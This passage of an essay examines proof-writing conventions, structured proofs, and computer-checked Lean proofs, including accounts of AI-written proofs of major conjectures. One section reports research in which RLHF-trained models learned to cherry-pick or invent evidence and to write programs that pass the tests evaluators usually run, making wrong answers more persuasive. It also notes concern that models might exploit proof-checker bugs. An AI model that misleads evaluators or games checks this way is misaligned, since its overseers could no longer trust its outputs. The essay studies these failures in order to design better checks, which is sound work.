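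Lamport's example comes from a calculus textbook by Michael Spivak. The theorem is that if the slope $f'(x)$ is positive throughout an interval, then $f$ is increasing there. Spivak's proof has four sentences. It takes two points with $a<b$, states that some $x$ between them has $f'(x)=\frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$, observes that this is positive, and concludes that $f(b)>f(a)$. In a shortened version of Lamport's form, it becomes:

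> *Step 1.* It is enough to take $a<b$ in the interval and show that $f(b)>f(a)$. *Proof:* definition of "increasing".
>
> *Step 2.* Some $x$ between $a$ and $b$ has $f'(x)=\frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$.
>
> - *Step 2.1.* $f$ has a slope at every point from $a$ to $b$. *Proof:* Step 1 and the theorem's assumption.
>
> - *Step 2.2.* $f$ is continuous from $a$ to $b$. *Proof:* Step 2.1, since a function is continuous wherever it has a slope.
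>
> - *Step 2.3.* Step 2 follows. *Proof:* Steps 2.1 and 2.2, and the mean value theorem.
>
> *Step 3.* The fraction in Step 2 is positive. *Proof:* Step 2 and the theorem's assumption.
>
> *Step 4.* The theorem follows. *Proof:* $b-a$ is positive, so $f(b)>f(a)$ by Step 3, and this is enough by Step 1.

Rewriting Spivak's proof in structured form revealed that Spivak never explains why comparing $a$ and $b$ proves the theorem. Lamport's first structured version also omitted something, the continuity of $f$, which the mean value theorem requires. He added it as Step 2.2 only after imagining a child who asks "Why?" at every step.

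The numbered form can also expose a false theorem. Suppose a writer forgets the word "interval" and claims the result for any function whose slope is positive wherever the function has a value. The function $-1/x$ is a counterexample. Its slope, $1/x^2$, is always positive, but its value falls from 1 at $x=-1$ to $-1$ at $x=1$. Spivak's four sentences would read as smoothly as before. In the numbered version, Step 2.1 would now require $-1/x$ to have a slope at every point from $-1$ to 1, and a reader who checks can see that the function has no value at 0.

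Lamport's evidence is mostly personal. He has used the form for nearly all his longer published proofs since 1991. He reports that a well-known textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, a result about infinite sets, contains an error that he rediscovered only by using the form. A mathematician later told him that he had tried the method on the same proof and found no error. When Lamport asked to see the attempt, the mathematician typed it up and, after hours of work, found the error. Lamport concludes that structure makes it "possible, not inevitable" to eliminate errors.

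In these stories, the person who found the error had structured the proof himself. A reader who receives a finished structure hasn't done that work, and a model might produce numbered steps without checking them carefully.

In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested a related format that the mathematician Uri Leron proposed in 1983. Its top level summarises the whole proof, and lower levels fill in the details. About 300 mathematics students at leading American universities each read one of two proofs, either in Leron's format or in the ordinary order, and then answered questions without looking back.

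The results were mixed. For one proof, 76% of those who read the structured version could pick out a good summary, compared with 63% of the others. For the other proof, only 63% of those who read the structured version could apply its ideas to examples, compared with 91% of the others. All the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. In separate interviews, 14 of 18 students complained that the structured proofs jumped around.

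These students had little or no practice with the format, and Leron's levels differ from Lamport's steps. The test also measured how well they understood correct proofs, so it can't show whether either format helps readers catch an incorrect one.

### What training on approval teaches

If a developer rewards proofs that people find convincing, the model may learn to be convincing when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two small models that are long out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a second model to predict people's ratings and uses its predictions as the reward.

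In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers tried two rewards, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. Neither made the model noticeably more accurate, but both made its wrong answers more persuasive:

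| Reward based on | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The trained models learned to select favourable evidence or invent it, and to argue consistently for false conclusions. Evaluators had three minutes to read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, so they had little chance of checking every piece of evidence. With more time they would probably have caught more of the false arguments.

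In the second task, programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so to imitate them, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the students accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often. The programs were less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Running tests requires no trust in a program's author, but it can still fail as a check if a model has learned which cases readers usually try.

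The mistakes of Kirchner's sneaky prover also became less obvious, but it was told to mislead, and these models were not. Current models and training methods are very different, so the percentages may not apply to them. But any reward based on approval favours wrong answers that evaluators accept.

AI graders may have a similar weakness, which could be why the legal reasoning template raised overall scores much more than it improved coverage.

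### Conventions that are cheap or costly to fake

Tao argues that generative AI is geared toward producing output that looks satisfactory, and so is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. Some writing conventions leave a much larger gap than others, because a wrong argument can follow them as easily as a correct one. A convention is harder to fake when following it gives the checker something that could show the argument to be wrong.

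| Convention | What a wrong proof needs in order to follow it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone, tidy layout, "clearly" | Nothing | Nothing |
| A vague reason, such as "by standard arguments" | Nothing | Very little, until somebody supplies the argument |
| Citation of a particular theorem | A theorem that seems to cover the step | Whether it exists and its conditions hold |
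| Explicit intermediate claims | A false claim or an invalid step, written out | Whether each claim holds in small cases |
| A stated range for each variable | A range that includes the case where the proof fails | The ends of the range |

Giving a reason for each step can either expose errors or hide them. A writer who cites the mean value theorem is claiming that its conditions hold, which a reader can check, but a writer who cited "the overlap property" in the horses proof would not be claiming anything checkable.

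Even a demanding convention protects readers only if someone checks. ChatGPT's invented court cases, for example, were exposed only when opposing lawyers searched for them. Suppose a proof has 20 citations, two of them false. A referee who looks up five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one false citation, and looking up ten raises the chance to 76%. The referee's choice of citations should be unpredictable, since the models in Wen's study learned to write programs that passed the tests people usually ran.

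Developers could therefore reward a citation only after a program has found the theorem and a checker has compared its conditions with the step. They could reward an intermediate claim only if it survives an attempt to find a counterexample. Rewarding untested reasons would mostly teach a model to supply reasons without making sure they are correct.

Punishing a model for bad style could also do harm. In a human proof, "clearly" sometimes marks a place where the writer has skipped a reason, so an experienced reader may check that step. If the model learned to avoid the word without supplying the reason, readers would lose a useful warning.

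### Marking the hardest step

The warning signs in human proofs are part of what Tao calls natural friction. His example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes Tao made when he was younger and "very frustrated". By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. AI polishing can remove typos and clumsy phrases, which only get in the way, but it can also remove the signs of difficulty.

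Tao describes how people learn from a proof as well as how they check it, and he doesn't measure either. Expert readers also have other ways to find the difficult places. The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study went back and forth most where a reason was missing, whether or not the author had flagged the step. But those proofs were a few lines long, and a referee with a hundred pages to read needs more help deciding where to slow down.

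A highly structured proof, like a highly polished one, can obscure which steps are routine and which are surprising. A referee told Lamport that his long proofs were tedious and didn't clearly separate the two. Lamport replied that prose would have been worse, but agreed that he should have added proof sketches, short comments that explain the idea and point out the key steps. Another referee found the structure very effective but also wanted a few words about the idea at the start.

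Model-written proofs could include something similar, such as a note saying which steps are hardest and why. Bourbaki used its dangerous-bend sign for a related purpose. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, one of them wrong, and a referee has time to check five carefully. Five steps chosen at random have a 25% chance of including the error. If the model marks five steps, and the steps it marks include the error 60% of the time, the referee should check those. If they include it only 10% of the time, the referee would do better to choose at random.

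But a model can easily fake such a mark by calling any impressive-looking step the hardest. If its reward depends on passing review, training may favour marks that lead referees away from the weak step. Developers could instead take the marks from a record of the work, for example by flagging steps where the solver's earlier attempts failed. They could test the marks on proofs whose errors referees have already found, to see whether marked steps contain more of the errors than chance would predict.

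That approach would still miss errors in steps the solver found easy. The false step in the horses proof looks routine, and Kempe presumably saw nothing difficult about making two swaps. To catch those errors, it might work better to give other models each step without its proof, ask them to prove it from the earlier steps, and mark the steps that most of them fail to prove. The models would sometimes fail to prove a true step or write a faulty proof of a false one, but the marks would no longer depend on what the solver found difficult.

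## Whether computer-checked proof replaces conventional writing

A referee with time to check only five of a proof's twenty steps has to guess where an error might be, whereas a computer can check all twenty. AI models now write Lean well enough to formalise research mathematics, so many new theorems could come with a fully computer-checked proof. Readers would then not need good writing to find out whether a theorem is true, and developers would lose one of the main reasons for training models to write conventionally.

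### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. The writer can spell the proof out or call automated commands that look for the missing steps. Either way, Lean expands the result into elementary steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by a rule of logic. If an automated command has a bug, or the AI that wrote the file made a mistake, the kernel should reject the faulty step.

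In the false proof about horses, a writer working on paper could say that the horses $h_2, \dots, h_n$ are in both groups and move on. In Lean, the writer has to supply a particular horse in both groups for every $n \ge 1$ before taking the next step. At $n=1$ there isn't one, so the writer can't complete the proof.

A proof's style doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it. To prove that $a+b=b+a$ for whole numbers, a writer can cite the library theorem `Nat.add_comm` or call `omega`, a command that works out the arithmetic automatically. The kernel accepts both. It would also accept a proof a thousand times as long, with meaningless names and the same lemma proved fifty times.

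The kernel is itself a program and could have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean's developers therefore recommend running several checkers written by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner hasn't seen a model try this unless somebody asked it to. He responded to the worry by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes ordinary set theory, as most mathematics does.

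### What the reader still has to check

A Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the certificate doesn't show that the statement means what the reader thinks it means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the writer had typed $n<0$ instead of $n \ge 3$, no natural number would meet the condition, so the statement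 would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Anyone who can read Lean would spot either mistake in a two-line statement. Other statements rest on long chains of definitions, and a reader has to check those too. Xena and Leech and colleagues give some idea of the range:

| Statement | What a reader must check beyond Lean's standard library |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis | 9 lines |
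| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (the statement alone) | over 10,000 lines |

The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. An AI system from the company Axiom has now proved in Lean that the list is complete, using definitions from an AI-written library. Xena reports that its author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. This makes some sense, because if a definition described the wrong group, a real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. However, a definition that was too loose could still go undetected.

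The reader also has to check the axioms, the assumptions a formal proof starts from. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any collection that has one, and things linked by a relation become equal when grouped by it. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. Any other axiom in the list is an extra assumption, and the placeholder "sorry" also appears there if the proof uses it.

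### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the function $\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$, which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$. If true, it limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the predicted number.

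Levent Alpöge's proof, released on 20 November 2026, also covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the full problem. Claude then did much of the remaining work, some of it in areas Alpöge had not mastered.

Alpöge published a short announcement and the Lean code, but no readable paper. He had a prose version but felt it was inappropriate to post. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it "slop". The proof of its first theorem began by observing that a real number other than $\tfrac12$ must be either larger or smaller than $\tfrac12$.

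The Lean version had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, but *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* points out that two files contain the whole claim. One defines the new statements, and the other proves them and the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the rest.

Checkers did not have to rely on Alpöge's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement for the Lean library Mathlib. It matches the textbook statement, except that it has to exclude the point $s=1$ because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib therefore gives $\zeta$ a value there.

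In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They gave four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

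They ran the checkers on an exported copy that can't execute any code, in case the original contained malicious code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared all 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out an altered definition. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from his own run and has published his scripts so that others can repeat the run.

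Nanoda, one of the independent checkers, took less than half an hour on Sutherland's machine, whereas the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture spent four years on it and were still not certain it was correct.

People then started to work out why the proof works. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into 14 components and finds that the difficulty lies in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes that holds throughout a series of long ranges. A zero with real part larger than $\tfrac12$ would make the sums break that bound, so there is no such zero. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs zeros to the right of $\tfrac12$ with zeros to the left, so there are none on the left either, apart from the ones at $-2$, $-4$ and so on. Lean has checked this later part of the argument separately, with the estimate as an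 explicit assumption. A reader can therefore rely on the outline before understanding where the estimate comes from.

The estimate itself is much harder to explain. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, had a 164-page draft of a guide by 21 November and a 265-page draft a day later. The guide follows the style of classical number theory, but it only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The theorem was already certain by then, so these gaps in the explanation don't cast doubt on it.

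### From 17 million lines to 76,000

By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the whole proof in far fewer lines. They published it in two editions:

| Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 |

Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. Its five theorems have the same statements as before, and six checkers accepted it.

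The compact edition is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original, so nearly all of the original's length was unnecessary. Files average just under 100 lines in both, but the compact edition has only 794 of them. The original's 17 million lines were a poor guide to the theorem's depth because most of them came from how that version was written, though the mathematics may still be very hard.

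The checking process would not have revealed this, because the kernel accepts both versions. A developer who rewarded a model only for proofs that the kernel accepts would reward both equally, so someone has to want a shorter proof for another reason. The same was true on a smaller scale earlier in the year, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. Hales reports that later pruning cut that code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

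Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so a proof can also be too short to read easily. But the readable edition is more than half as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which hardly anyone reads. No one has tested how well mathematicians can follow either edition.

### OpenAI's proofs

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have solutions that break down after a finite time if an external force acts on the fluid. The company published a 166-page proof in prose and a formal version in Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the prose "mostly incomprehensible" but see little doubt that the solution is correct. The formal proof gave mathematicians confidence they could hardly have got from the prose version. They were still angry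 about how OpenAI had obtained the result and credited earlier ideas.

Formal proofs covered much less of OpenAI's October release. The 722 papers concerned 372 open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. In notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

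Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Within four days of the release, another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version. Lean's kernel catches errors such as a wrong sign, which a tired referee can miss. But all three failed because of the same error, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so this case is weak evidence of how much safer the formalised papers are. It does show how a mistake can spread through papers that build on each other. OpenAI's 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody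 had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

A paper's Lean code may prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "formalised in Lean" next to the title could easily have assumed it did.

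Avigad and colleagues admire much of the mathematics in the release but complain of "a remarkable disregard for readers". They describe most of the prose as impenetrable and say that many of the papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. These differences are harder to notice when a paper is impenetrable, because a reader has to understand both versions to see them.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

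De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee. Historically, a proof has been something that people can share and understand. In principle, a reader can follow it and see that the theorem is true without trusting anybody, and De Toffoli and Duede think this sets proof apart from evidence in the sciences. They accept that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs are widely seen as the ideal. But they suggest that the flood of AI-written formal proofs might make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

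Their opponents can answer that the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands the proof. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability "in support of science and civilization", and a formal proof provides both. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of existing results assume the Riemann hypothesis. They all now hold without that assumption, and nobody had to understand Alpöge's argument first.

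I find the point about trust weaker than it looks. Most mathematicians who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through Wiles's proof, and rely on the referees and experts who have. Someone who doubts the Riemann proof can download it and, with a large enough computer, run several checkers on it, so they depend on software and hardware rather than on Alpöge's word. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that this is like trusting an instrument, so the evidence is the kind a scientist has. That seems right, but there are several independent checkers, two of which have their own proofs of correctness, so the remaining doubt is probably smaller than for any long proof that only people have read.

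Their point about understanding is much stronger. Alpöge had not yet mastered all of the proof when he released it. A certificate does little to help a number theorist adapt the method to another problem, and this is the gap between Tao's second stage and his later ones.

The two sides want much the same thing next. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work that explains the new ideas, and Alpöge intends to write the argument up properly. They disagree mostly about whether to use the word "proof" before that happens.

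A formal proof changes what the write-up has to do. An ordinary paper has to include enough routine detail for a referee to check every step. If Lean has already checked the theorem, the write-up can omit much of that detail and give more space to the ideas, as long as the prose follows the same argument as the code. Conventions that help readers verify routine steps then matter less, but an overview, a sensible order and good citations matter as much as before because Lean doesn't check them.

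### Conventions for formal code

People who write Lean have writing conventions, although Lean's kernel doesn't check them. The best-known are those of Mathlib, a library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. An author who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

Authors have to find a theorem before they can cite it, so Mathlib's contributors name each theorem after what it states. For example, `lt_of_le_of_ne` is the theorem that $a<b$ if $a\le b$ and $a\ne b$. The name stands for "less than, from less than or equal, from not equal", and someone who knows the pattern can often guess a name without searching. Other rules cover layout and documentation. Lines should have at most 100 characters, each file should open with a description of its contents, and each definition needs a comment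 saying what it is. Contributors should also state results generally enough for others to reuse. Automatic tools check some of these rules, and human reviewers have to approve each contribution before it enters the library.

Reviewers also check that definitions mean what mathematicians intend, which the kernel can't do. People could certify the Riemann proof in a day partly because its statement used definitions that experts had already vetted. The classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, depended on thousands of lines of definitions that perhaps nobody had read closely. So conventions still contribute to correctness in formal mathematics, but through the statements rather than the proofs.

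Avigad and colleagues, several of whom have long experience with Lean, give a further reason for these standards. They think a formal proof of a theorem that nobody doubted is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics, and that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." In February 2026 Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formalisation of the sphere-packing theorem in eight dimensions that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team tried to tidy the AI's code but decided it would be easier to discard it and write their own, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect the 13 million lines in which Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem to be of little lasting use.

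That seems too strong for a new result. The Navier–Stokes code removed a serious doubt, and the first Riemann proof gave Sernau's team something to shorten. Liehr and colleagues more usefully distinguish verifying a single paper from building a library. An author who only wants to know whether a lemma is right can accept ugly code, but code that other people or models will build on needs to follow the conventions.

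The quality of formal libraries also matters for models, because they work from libraries as people do. Avigad and colleagues envisage AI systems that write formal proofs as they reason, using the compiler to find and discard wrong steps. The researchers think this will require a comprehensive library of much higher quality than anything produced in a rush. If so, developers have a practical reason to train models to write Lean in Mathlib's style, even though each proof would be equally valid in another style.

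The size of a proof can also limit who can check it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat code, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Leiden working group wanted anybody to be able to verify an argument without proprietary equipment, and shorter code makes that more feasible.

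### Arguments that Lean can't check

Suppose the ticket inspector wrote her case about the snails in Lean. If she took as axioms that every animal on a train needs a ticket and that a snail is an animal, the kernel would accept a proof that the teacher has to pay. If the teacher replaced the second axiom with one defining "animal" in this regulation as a dog, a cat or a rabbit, the kernel would accept a proof that the snails travel free. Both arguments are valid, but the parties disagree about which axiom matches the law, and a judge has to decide that by reading the regulation and earlier cases. A formal version might expose a missing step in a long statute or contract, but most serious legal disputes are about what the words mean.

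In science, computer-checked proof similarly can't verify the data. In the trial of the cough syrup, Lean could confirm the calculation of how often a useless drug passes at least one of ten tests. It couldn't show whether the researchers measured ten outcomes and reported one, or whether the doctors knew which patients would get the syrup. Physicists and economists can formalise the mathematics in a paper, but the measurements would enter as assumptions. Readers still need the registered plan, the methods section and the qualifications beside each number to judge those assumptions.
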